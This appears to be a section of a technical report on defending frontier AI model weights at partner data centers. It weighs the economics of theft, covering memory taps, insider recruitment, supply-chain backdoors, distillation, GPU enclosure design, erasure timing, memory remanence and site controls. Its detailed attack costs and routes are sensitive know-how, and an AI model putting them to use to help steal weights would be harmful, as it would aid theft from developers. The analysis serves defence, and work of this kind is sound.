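Vendors leave some attacks out of scope because they expect few attackers to find them worthwhile. NVIDIA excludes opening the GPU package as highly impractical, and the Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make theft uneconomic. Neither says how much the data is worth. Both judgments cover general-purpose products, which customers also use for payrolls and medical records. A frontier model could be worth thousands of times as much to a thief as such records, which can make an excluded attack worthwhile.

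Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors also expect the operator to provide physical security, so cost is not the only reason for the exclusions. Relying on the operator can be sensible even for very valuable data if the operator secures the site well.

### When an attack pays

On average, an attack pays when

pV > C + qL

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds.
- V is the value of the weights to the attacker.
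- C is the cost of the attack, including people as well as equipment.
- q is the chance that the attacker gets caught.
- L is the loss that follows, such as prison, lost business or a diplomatic crisis.

Dividing by p gives the break-even value of the data, (C + qL) / p. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of success, no risk of getting caught and no costs besides equipment. If a memory-tapping setup costs $170,000, as previously estimated, the break-even value is $17 million. With the $1,000 setup in TEE.fail, it falls to $100,000. The lower price makes a lot of ordinary business data profitable to attack, but a frontier model was already worth more than the old threshold of $17 million.

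The inequality applies better to criminals and companies, which care about money, than to intelligence services. It also measures the attacker's gain, not the harm to others. A terrorist group might do enormous damage with a stolen model without making any money from it. A developer can use the inequality to judge who is likely to attempt a theft, but should base its security budget on the harm a theft would do.

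### What the weights are worth

Training cost is the easiest figure to find. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using estimates through July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive training run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

The cost of the final training run can understate V, because that run is a small part of the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of the models it released. Final runs accounted for 23% of this kind of spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments,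 synthetic data and models that were never released. Training cost can also overstate V, because a thief who would never have trained a frontier model doesn't save that cost by stealing one.

Research spending gives a higher figure. Anthropic spent a reported $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a thief gets one finished model without the lessons from failed experiments, which also help the developer build its next model. Denain and Wu add that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost, so even a rival company wouldn't save the full amount by stealing the weights.

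Commercial figures are higher still. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and in a June analyst note, Rolfes (2026, *Anthropic*) asks what could justify a valuation of $965 billion. A thief would not get most of that value by stealing the weights, because the company also has customers, staff, $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A stolen model would also be hard to sell openly.

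A good model doesn't guarantee much revenue. China's best models are only months behind the American ones, yet Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Lower prices and restricted markets probably explain part of the gap.

The strategic value of the weights has no market price. A state might want them for hacking or weapons research, or to speed up its own AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If so, a model that is good at AI research could be worth more to a competitor than the revenue it earns from customers. RAND's $1 billion budget for an SL5 operation doesn't establish this value, because it is an assumption about what a state could spend.

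These figures range from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and the highest ones mostly measure things a thief can't take. The examples below assume the weights are worth $1 billion, which is more than a typical final training run costs and less than a leading company spends on research in a year. A developer should repeat the calculation with its own figure.

### How quickly the value falls

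A stolen model loses much of its value once an equally good one is free. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can show how soon that happens. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a proprietary model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights coming out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. Several earlier flagship releases were between two and six months behind.

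Other measurements give longer lags, depending on the ability tested:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

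Developers can tune their models to public tests more easily than to private ones, knowingly or not, so public scores may make V appear to fall faster than it does.

Suppose a frontier model is worth $250 million to a thief for each month that no free model matches it, and nothing afterwards. If a free model matches it T months after release and the theft happens t months after release, the stolen weights are worth V = $250 million × (T − t).

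| Lag of open models | Stolen on release day | Stolen after 1 month | Stolen after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (2.1 months) | $525 million | $275 million | Nothing |
| 4 months | $1 billion | $750 million | $250 million |
| 6.5 months | $1.63 billion | $1.38 billion | $875 million |
| 9 months | $2.25 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

A slow attack is therefore worth less, but only the time it takes after a model's release matters. An attacker can spend a year developing a method on spare hardware without reducing the value of the weights, as long as the theft itself is quick. The ability to forge attestation reports also stays valuable after one model's weights have lost their value, because it works for each new model.

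The lag also starts at public release, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer loads weights at a partner site before launch, a thief could have them before the lag starts.

A model's danger doesn't fade in the same way as its commercial value. Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, argues in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a model someone can use to do something terrible stays dangerous after its developer releases a better one. That is true when the better model is proprietary, because its developer can monitor and restrict its use. But a free model with the same dangerous ability would remove the reason to steal. The relevant lag is therefore the time until a free model has that particular ability, which could be very long if open developers hold it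 back.

### An example with a $1 billion model

With V at $1 billion and p at 1%, the expected gain is $10 million, which is 10,000 times the price of the TEE.fail equipment. That price would not deter anyone who wants a frontier model.

Equipment is a small part of C, since an attacker also has to pay specialists and recruit people with access. Suppose ten specialists work for six months at $200,000 a year each, which costs $1 million, and a technician and an administrator at the site receive $500,000 each. C is then about $2 million. If the attacker also has a 10% chance of getting caught and would lose $20 million, qL adds another $2 million. The expected cost is then $4 million in total, and the attacker still gains $6 million on average.

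The assumptions can be changed one at a time to see what would stop it:

- If the equipment cost 100 times as much, the total would rise by only about $100,000, or 2.5%.
- If the chance of getting caught rose from 10% to 40%, the attack would only break even.
- If the chance of success fell from 1% to 0.4%, it would also only break even.
- Smaller changes to both would be enough. At a 0.6% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting caught, gain and cost are both $6 million.

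Access control lowers p, and detection raises q. At a partner site, these have to deter attackers in place of the equipment's price, which vendors expected to be the deterrent. Time also helps, because the weights lose value after release. If an attack costs $4 million in total, V has to be above $400 million for it to be worthwhile, so with a four-month lag the thieves would need to succeed within about ten weeks of the model's release.

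The least certain number here is p. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on the feasibility of attacks through software and stolen passwords, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence operations. RAND also points out that its feasibility scores apply to a single operation. If ten groups each made one independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the developer would have almost a 10% chance of losing the weights.

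### Cheaper routes

A rational thief would choose the most profitable attack, which may not involve a TEE at all. RAND's catalog of 38 attack routes includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among job candidates. It also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Nevo expected someone to use such a cable if an attacker left it on a technology company's cable shelf.

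Attacks through suppliers can cost the attacker little per victim. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software. About 18,000 organizations installed it. According to Nevo, the group picked more than 200 of them for further attack and had about 14 months of undetected access.

A competitor may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each answer was 2,000 tokens long, the answers would have cost about $520,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's October 2026 price of $20 per million tokens. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model while the extraction was under way, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic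 to the new model within 24 hours. Distillation transfers only part of a model's ability, but it carries much less legal risk than bribing a technician.

The next table compares three ways of stealing the $1 billion model. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works.

| Route | p | pV | C | qL | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit someone who can edit the key policy | 3% | $30 million | $3 million | $4 million | $23 million |
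| Tap CPU memory with two insiders' help | 1% | $10 million | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |
| Open GPU packages | 0.5% | $5 million | $15 million | $2 million | −$12 million |

With these numbers, a developer gains very little by paying for tap-proof CPU memory, because a sensible thief would recruit the policy editor anyway. If the developer instead requires several people to approve each policy change, and this cuts the chance of success through the editor to 0.3%, a thief who tries it loses $4 million on average. Tapping the memory then becomes the thief's best option.

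The ranking also depends on who is attacking. A criminal abroad has no way into the building and will probably start with the network or the developer's staff. A technician who already services the servers has no influence over the key policy, so the memory tap may be the easiest route. Cheaper routes are a good reason to fix those first, but the hardware exclusions are still a risk.

### Computing power and know-how

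The need for computers to run stolen weights is only a minor obstacle for a small group. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), which gives a rough idea of what a near-frontier model costs to run. At that rate, generating 100 million output tokens a day would cost $1,000 a day. The example model fits on four Rubin GPUs, which a criminal group could plausibly rent.

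For a thief who wants to serve millions of customers, computing power is a major obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure includes training. Only a large company or a state could use a stolen model on that scale.

Nevo considers know-how minor compared with producing the weights, and adds that a thief can remove the safety training by training the model further. At a partner site, the developer's inference program runs on the same machines as the weights, so a thief may be able to steal it too.

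The need for computing power therefore lowers V by different amounts for different thieves. A criminal group can't collect the commercial value but can still use the model for hacking, where V includes only the model's advantage over free ones. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A lone technician, who has little use for a model, would value the weights at whatever a buyer would pay. The inequality should then use the buyer's V, because it determines how much the buyer can offer.

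### A method used more than once

The GPU row in the table charges the whole cost of developing the method to one theft. Suppose $14 million of the $15 million is for development and each use costs $1 million. Over n uses, the average cost is

C = $14 million / n + $1 million

With the $2 million for the risk of getting caught included, the attack breaks even at seven uses and is profitable after that. Each use has to be against a new model, because a second copy of the same weights is worth nothing to the thief. A company that wants one model would give up on this attack, but an intelligence service that expects to target every important model for years might go ahead, especially if it already has the laboratory and the staff.

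This is why RAND warns that states can reuse a technique cheaply. A developer estimating the cost of an attack on a GPU should therefore include the cost of repeating the attack as well as the cost of the first one.

### When an exclusion is unacceptable

An exclusion is unacceptable when the excluded attack would be worth the cost to an attacker the developer means to stop, and that attacker has no better way to get the weights. The developer then has to lower p, raise q, use different hardware or keep the model off the site. If the attacker does have a better way, that weakness matters more for now. The developer should fix it first and then repeat the calculation, because the excluded attack may have become the attacker's best option.

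Intel's and AMD's exclusion of memory taps fails this test where the partner's technicians can work on servers unsupervised. The equipment is cheap, researchers have demonstrated the main steps on current Intel servers, and a technician may have no easier way to get the weights. The exclusion could be acceptable in a building where nobody opens a server alone and the developer controls which machines receive keys.

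NVIDIA's exclusion of attacks on the GPU package is easier to accept for most attackers. No one has publicly demonstrated reading weights out of a data-center GPU's HBM, doing so would probably cost millions, and the key server and the CPU are usually easier to attack. The exclusion becomes a serious problem when the attacker is a cloud operator or host state that can reuse the method, runs little risk of punishment and can't use the easier routes.

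## Comparing GPU packages with tamper-responsive security modules

Accelerator makers rely on the GPU package being hard to open. Published descriptions of NVIDIA's GPU TEE mention no sensor to detect an attempt to open the package and no circuit to erase the weights in response. Because banks also keep valuable secrets on machines that other people can touch, they have for decades used security modules that detect tampering and erase those secrets.

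### How a security module protects its keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them for other computers. When a customer enters a PIN at a cash machine, for example, the bank's server can pass the encrypted PIN to an HSM, which checks it with a key that never leaves the module in plaintext.

The 4770, a card for IBM's z16 mainframes, is the latest generation of IBM's cryptographic cards. The card's security policy, published by IBM (2023), describes its tamper response, the automatic destruction of secrets when someone intrudes:

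1. An envelope around the electronics contains a mesh of conductors. A tamper controller monitors the mesh all the time, and a drill or probe that goes through it sets off an alarm.
2. Other sensors measure the temperature, how fast it changes, and the supply voltages.
3. A battery keeps this system running when the server is off. IBM's *Replacing coprocessor batteries*, a manual page for the previous model, describes two lithium coin cells and warns staff not to remove either without connecting a fresh one first.
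4. On a serious alarm, the controller clears the memory that holds the card's most important keys in less than a millisecond. The card's application software plays no part in this.
5. The card never works again, because its startup code needs the secrets that the controller erased.

IBM calls a serious alarm a hard tamper event. In a soft tamper event, the card keeps its secrets but stops working until conditions return to normal.

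| Condition | Soft event | Hard event |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the mesh | None | Any penetration |
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | None | Below 2.4 V |

The card responds so quickly because it has very little to erase. It keeps its long-term private keys in flash memory, encrypted with an AES key held in the erasable memory. Once the controller destroys the AES key, the private keys can no longer be decrypted. Cryptech's open-source HSM design is similar, with a master-key memory of about 1,024 bits (128 bytes).

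HSMs differ in how they respond to losing battery power. The IBM card erases its secrets as the battery runs low. According to Entrust's *Physical Security*, the manual for a competing product line, one Entrust card can respond to a removed battery only when mains power returns. The card then flashes a code to confirm that it has erased its unprotected secrets. If the code doesn't appear, the owner has to physically destroy the card.

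### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. It sets four levels of security, and the physical requirements for hardware build on each other:

| Level | Physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts and enclosure |
| 2 | An opaque exterior, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover or door; vents that block probes; protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, or tests showing that they don't compromise security |
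| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers erasure; active protection against extreme temperatures and voltages; protection against fault injection |

Most of the published certificates for the products in this section use the older FIPS 140-2, which has the same four levels but required the temperature and voltage protections only at Level 4. The IBM card is rated Level 4 overall. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that four devices had the top rating in April 2025, all from IBM or a smaller company called Private Machines.

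A certificate covers a particular combination of hardware and firmware. Under IBM's policy, any other firmware needs its own validation. Accelerator makers update firmware often, so under the same rule a developer might have to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest security fixes.

The certificate also applies only inside a defined boundary. Entrust's nShield Connect is a box with a seal and switches on its lid, but its Level 3 certificate covers only the card inside. A partner who advertises "FIPS-certified hardware" may mean one module in a server whose GPUs have no such protection.

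The level doesn't measure how much an attack would cost, and some attacks may fall outside the evaluation. IBM's data sheet lists side-channel protection for the 4770, but the security policy marks the category "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. The Level 4 rating is therefore not independent evidence of side-channel protection.

Strong physical protection also does not prevent software flaws. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University exploited the banking software on an IBM 4758, an earlier card with top-rated hardware, to extract its keys without having to go through the mesh.

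A certified HSM is a good place for a developer at a partner site to store the model key, but it would still release the key to an attacker who presents a convincing forged attestation report.

### How attackers have beaten meshes

Nobody has publicly broken the physical protection of the current IBM and Private Machines devices. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Makers usually keep their designs secret, so outside researchers have had little chance to test them.

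Researchers have defeated weaker designs. In 2008, Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University tapped two certified payment terminals without triggering their tamper response. The protection left a route to a wire that carried card details and PINs in plaintext. In 2010, the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky reported extracting secrets from an Infineon security chip that had a protective mesh built into the die. The work took months and required a focused ion beam.

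The payment terminals failed because the protected area didn't cover every plaintext connection. The same gap would be a serious risk in an accelerator server, which has many more of these connections. A mesh can also fail where it does cover the target, as the Infineon chip's did, if the attacker has a laboratory and samples to practice on.

Evaluators also consider attacks on the parts around the mesh. ENISA's guidance covers the mesh's connector, the resin, the sensors, the processor that reads them and the battery. A developer assessing an enclosure should ask the maker which of these parts have been tested, because a fine mesh gives little protection if an attacker can disable the circuit that monitors it.

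### Why a GPU is harder to enclose

| | IBM 4770 | Data-center GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | At most 23 watts | Up to 1,200 watts for a Blackwell B200 |
| Connections | One PCIe link with four lanes, plus power and a few minor ports | Thousands of contacts under the package |
| Secrets | A few keys | Up to 288 gigabytes of plaintext on a Rubin |
| Power when unplugged | Battery | None |
| Repair | Nobody opens the module | Staff replace boards, trays and cooling parts |

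The B200 produces about 50 times as much heat as the IBM card, so a protective layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure, but then air or liquid has to cross the boundary. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. The sensors also need thresholds suited to an accelerator, because the IBM card treats a rapid temperature change as a possible attack, and a GPU heats up quickly whenever a large job starts.

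A mesh around a GPU package would have to let all the power and data connections through without leaving gaps. A chip that uses 1,200 watts at 0.8 volts, roughly typical for a processor core, draws 1,500 amperes. That current needs a great many contacts, and the data links need more. If the enclosure also contained the voltage regulators, power could enter at 48 volts, which would take only 25 amperes and far fewer conductors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names the fast links between chips, along with cooling, as a major unsolved problem for tamper-responsive enclosures.

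**Size and servicing.** A larger enclosure avoids some of these problems but is more likely to contain something that breaks. Suppose that each GPU has a 5% chance per year of needing repair, independently of the others. The chance that an enclosure with n GPUs needs opening is then 1 − 0.95^n:

| Enclosure | GPUs | Chance of a repair within a year | Share of weights inside (one copy, split evenly over a rack) |
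|---|---|---|---|
| One package | 1 | 5% | 1.4% |
| One tray | 4 | 19% | 5.6% |
| One rack | 72 | 98% | 100% |

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs so that nobody has to open the enclosure when one fails. On the same assumption, a sealed rack would lose about 13 of its 72 GPUs over four years. An operator might accept that for a very sensitive model, but the rack would also need spare pumps, power supplies and network parts.

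Some parts can stay outside the protected area. On the nShield Connect, staff can replace a fan tray or power supply without triggering an alarm, and baffles behind the vents stop anyone from inserting tools. An accelerator tray could use the same approach for parts that never handle plaintext.

IBM requires its card to stay within set environmental limits from the day of manufacture because the card's sensors are active even in a warehouse. The card must be stored between 1 °C and 60 °C, and it is shipped in an insulated box with gel packs. A GPU can be shipped normally because it has no sensors running in transit.

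A battery-backed enclosure could detect an intrusion during shipping, but it couldn't erase the GPU's identity key as the IBM card erases its own keys, because the manufacturer burns the GPU's key into permanent fuses. The enclosure would need its own erasable key, and the developer's key server would have to require a signature made with that key.

False alarms would make IBM's approach costly for accelerators, because a hard event permanently disables the card. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs in individual enclosures, and each enclosure has a 0.1% chance per year of a false alarm. The site would lose ten GPUs a year on average. If each enclosure instead held a rack of 72 GPUs and had the same false alarm rate, the average loss would be the same, but the site would lose a whole rack about every seven years. A rack enclosure also has more sensors and a larger surface that could cause a false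 alarm.

Protecting weights doesn't require such a drastic response, because the developer has other copies. The enclosure could erase the weights without disabling the hardware. Once an inspection had ruled out a real intrusion, reloading the example model over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 13 minutes.

### Erasing the weights in time

An HSM protects stored data by destroying the key that encrypts it. This doesn't work for weights in HBM because they are already in plaintext. If a GPU erased its attestation key, its session keys and the model key, every weight in its memory would still be readable.

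The tamper response would have to overwrite the memory itself. The minimum time is the amount of memory divided by the speed at which the GPU can write to it:

t = 288 gigabytes / 22 terabytes per second = 13 milliseconds

That estimate uses the higher of two published bandwidth figures for Rubin. At the 19.2 terabytes per second used earlier, overwriting the memory takes 15 milliseconds. Both estimates assume that every memory channel runs at full speed and that the GPU starts writing immediately, so a real system would take longer, whereas the IBM card finishes in less than one millisecond.

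The time also depends on how the software distributes the weights. If the example model is split evenly over 72 GPUs, each holds 13.9 gigabytes and could overwrite its share in 0.7 milliseconds. If each group of four GPUs holds a full copy, each GPU holds 250 gigabytes and needs 13 milliseconds. Splitting each copy over more GPUs therefore also makes the weights easier to erase in time, as long as each GPU can locate its share.

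Thirteen milliseconds is short compared with the time it takes to drill through an enclosure. It is harder to keep the GPU's power supply, clock and memory controller all working while an attacker tries to disable them. Supplying the energy is a minor problem, because running the GPU at 1,200 watts for 15 milliseconds takes 18 joules, which capacitors inside the enclosure could store.

The erase command also needs a protected route. An enclosure that relied on the host to start the erasure, or on the unprotected completion signals that Gu and colleagues found on the H100, would let the site's administrator interfere. The IBM card's hardware performs the erasure on its own, without relying on the host.

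Mechanisms that destroy the processor don't necessarily protect the weights, which are in separate memory dies. Disabling the processor first could stop it from overwriting them. Petrie and Aarne discuss several such mechanisms, including microscopic links that permanently change a chip's circuits, mainly as ways to prevent someone from using a captured accelerator.

Memory encryption would reduce the problem to the one HSMs already solve. If the GPU encrypted its HBM with a temporary key held on the processor die, the tamper response would only have to erase 32 bytes, plus any plaintext in the processor's caches. But NVIDIA hasn't confirmed that any of its GPUs encrypt HBM this way.

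### How long unpowered memory keeps data

Cutting the power stops the overwriting but doesn't clear the memory at once. HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory normally restores it many times a second. Without power, the data gradually fades.

In 2008, J. Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton University measured how long the memory modules of the time kept their data without power. At room temperature, the modules lost their data over seconds to tens of seconds. When cooled to about −50 °C, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes. *HSM Technology Today*, a primer on security modules, cites this kind of cooling attack as a reason to monitor temperature.

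These figures don't apply directly to HBM. It uses newer memory cells and sits beside a hot processor, which should make its data fade faster. An attacker also can't unplug it and move it to another computer, as the Princeton team could with ordinary modules. Restarting the GPU doesn't help the attacker either, because the GPU wipes its memory before the host can access it. The attacker would have to keep the package cold while opening it and connecting to the memory, which nobody has publicly demonstrated on a data-center GPU.

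However, model weights could be more useful than keys after some of the data has faded. A key with wrong bits doesn't decrypt anything until the thief corrects it. If 1% of the bits in the example model changed at random, about 4% of its 4-bit weights would be wrong (1 − 0.99^4). A neural network might still work to some extent with that many errors, and further training might repair it. A developer should therefore ask for measurements of how long data in HBM takes to become unusable, at both low and normal temperatures.

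An enclosure can help by delaying the attacker. If it takes ten minutes to open and the memory loses its contents within one minute, the weights are safe even if the overwrite fails. The enclosure has to prevent rapid cooling during that time, so it needs temperature sensors and a way to overwrite the weights before the memory gets too cold.

### Enclosing a chip, a tray or a rack

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is mainly meant to let AI developers prove they are following rules, such as a treaty limit on training, without revealing their models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-responsive enclosure that contains the accelerator, all its memory and a "guarantee processor" that checks the data going in and out. An intrusion wipes the secrets on both processors, including the key that signs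 claims about the accelerator. It can also disable the accelerator permanently.

The same design could protect weights at a partner site, but it would have to clear HBM as well as keys. It would also have to prevent the operator from stealing the weights even once, whereas some treaty uses require only that tampering with many machines be detectable.

Petrie and Aarne compare several places to put the boundary. If it surrounds the chip, an attacker would need advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, and nobody would have to open the enclosure for repairs. But the accelerator's maker would have to build it in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that protected accelerators would displace the others in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the maker starts work.

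An enclosure around a tray that contains both GPUs and CPUs would also cover the CPU memory. This is a large advantage because attacks like TEE.fail start there, and an enclosure around the GPU alone wouldn't stop them. The tray's outgoing links would still need encryption.

A tray enclosure could also make a stolen Intel key less useful. If the developer's key server required signatures from both the enclosure's key and an Intel key, an attacker who took an Intel key from a processor elsewhere would lack the enclosure's signature. The attacker would have to break into an approved tray and extract its key before the tamper response erased it. This is an inference from the flexHEG design, and the protection works only if the enclosure's key is independent of the CPU's.

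An enclosure **around a rack** has more room for cooling and needs less adapting to a particular GPU. Plaintext NVLink traffic could stay inside it. But one successful intrusion would give the attacker access to every GPU in the rack, and frequent repairs would give staff legitimate reasons to open the door.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a still larger boundary, a metal enclosure around eight racks with sensors, radio jamming and inspections. The estimated cost of materials is below 1% of the cluster's cost. The proposal, which came from a three-week study, aims to limit secret communication to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, the example model would take about 50 years to leak, but a 32-byte model key would take a twentieth of a second. The enclosure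 wouldn't erase anything if someone broke in.

### Enclosures without batteries

A battery needs replacing, and a dead one can either destroy the secrets or leave them unprotected. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids this problem by generating a key from tiny manufacturing differences. For an enclosure, these could be differences in the mesh's electrical properties, which no manufacturer can reproduce exactly. The system measures the mesh each time it starts and calculates the key from the result. If someone has cut or drilled the mesh, the measurement changes and the system can't calculate the correct key.

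This approach needs no power, so it suits a server in a warehouse or on a truck. After an intrusion, the server couldn't sign the attestation report that the developer's key server requires, and would therefore never receive the model key or the weights.

The mesh is much less useful once the weights are loaded. Generating the key can take seconds, which Petrie and Aarne consider too slow to stop some attacks, and destroying the mesh does not erase plaintext already in HBM. While the server is running, it also needs active sensors, which can draw power then. A combined design could use the mesh to check for intrusions while the power was off and to trigger an overwrite while it was on.

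The PUF's key is also in the circuits while the system uses it, and an attacker with a laboratory might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

### What companies had built by late 2026

The closest certified product is a server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* lists Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 as a stand-alone module with a Level 4 enclosure that immediately erases its secrets after physical tampering. *Private Machines*, a partner page from the software company HashiCorp, promotes the related ENFORCER SRX1 as the first "cloud-ready server" with a Level 4 certificate. This shows that the protection can cover more than a small card. Neither description mentions an AI accelerator, so neither is evidence that the enclosure could cool one. A newer version, the R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3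 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025).

Enclosures for accelerators are at an earlier stage. The startup TamperSec develops them to prevent weight theft and other tampering. According to a recruitment post by jonathan h, the company was looking for engineers to design and prototype the hardware. A team listed in the PL Network directory has demonstrated prototypes for tamper-proof computing hardware and raised philanthropic funding. Neither source includes test results for a current data-center GPU.

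*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk, reported attempts to destroy an NVIDIA P100, a much older GPU, with small explosives. Some tests destroyed the chip and others left it intact. Any practical version would need safety approval and permits.

Progress has been slower than some advocates hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a target of guaranteeable chips by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that existing anti-tamper techniques had not been extensively tested with high-performance AI chips. In April 2026, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described hardware mechanisms for AI governance as largely unexamined from an engineering perspective.

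No company appears to have announced a certified tamper-responsive enclosure for a current data-center GPU, although the SL5 draft standard calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data. Apple uses tamper switches on its own AI servers, so a large operator can deploy simpler detection, but a switch on a case is a much weaker barrier than a mesh around the electronics.

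A developer who is offered an enclosure for a partner site should ask to see it tested at full load, with the power cut and with the temperature falling. The test should measure how much of the weights remains in memory after each alarm. A certificate for the module that stores the keys doesn't cover this.

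## Choosing site controls to cover what the hardware leaves out

A developer whose GPUs lack tamper-responsive enclosures has to guard against physical attacks with locks, staff rules and contract terms. The table lists seven controls in the order a buyer would usually impose them.

| Control | Attacker it stops | Attacker it misses | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the machines | Operator that opens or moves servers as "routine maintenance" | Host state that orders its own people in | A machine is offline or missing without explanation |
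| Locked cage and cameras | Intruders, other tenants, staff with no work in the cage | Authorized technician; remote administrator | The door opens with no matching work order, or footage has a gap |
| Two-person work on racks | Lone technician | Two technicians who collude; a team the operator sends | Only one badge enters, or a short job takes hours |
| Control of spare and failed parts | Repair staff, recyclers, suppliers of altered spares | Operator that declares working parts faulty | Serial numbers don't match, or too many parts fail |
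| Allow-list of CPUs and GPUs | Thief with a key from a processor elsewhere | Anyone who can tap a listed machine | A machine that is switched off requests a key |
| Location proof | Partner that secretly runs the model in another building | The company that vouches for the location | Inspectors can't find a listed machine in its rack |
| Strict key-release rules | One corrupt policy editor; a forged request at an odd time | Forged request that coincides with a real restart | The key server gets more requests than there are machines |

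The partner normally keeps the records that would reveal most of these failures. The contract should therefore require the partner to send door logs, camera footage and work orders to the developer as they are created, before anyone at the site has time to edit them.

### Custody of the machines

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) separates three roles at a cloud site: providing the hardware, managing the host software and operating the CVM. One company often fills all three. NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal lets the developer manage the host software but leaves the hardware with the site's operator. If the developer buys the servers and puts them in the partner's building, it takes over the hardware role too. The partner then has no routine reason to open a server or send one away, but it still controls the building's doors and power.

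A cage is a fenced area with its own lock inside a shared hall. Cameras in the aisle can't see inside a server's case, where a technician would fit a memory interposer. But fitting one requires shutting the server down. The developer can therefore compare the footage with the restarts recorded in its key server's log, and inspect any server that restarted while someone was in the cage for a different job.

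General claims about a building's security are weak evidence that its servers are protected from physical attack. On the day TEE.fail became public, Phala (2025) said there was "no feasible path" for such an attack on its servers, citing Tier-3+ data centers with biometric access, video surveillance and audits. But the usual tier scale grades how well a data center keeps running during faults, not who can open a server, and biometric locks admit the site's own technicians. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centers for frontier training as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value that capable states and skilled insiders will target them. The same reasoning applies to sites that only run a model, since the weights they hold are equally valuable.

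The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorized people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times. The rule works better if the two can't choose each other. Suppose two of a site's 15 technicians work for a thief. There are 105 possible pairs, so if the developer draws pairs at random, each visit has about a 1% chance of pairing those two. Over 100 visits, the chance of pairing them at least once is 62%. Requiring one of the two people to be the developer's own employee removes this risk, unless the thief recruits that employee as well. Whoever watches must also be able to recognize an interposer.

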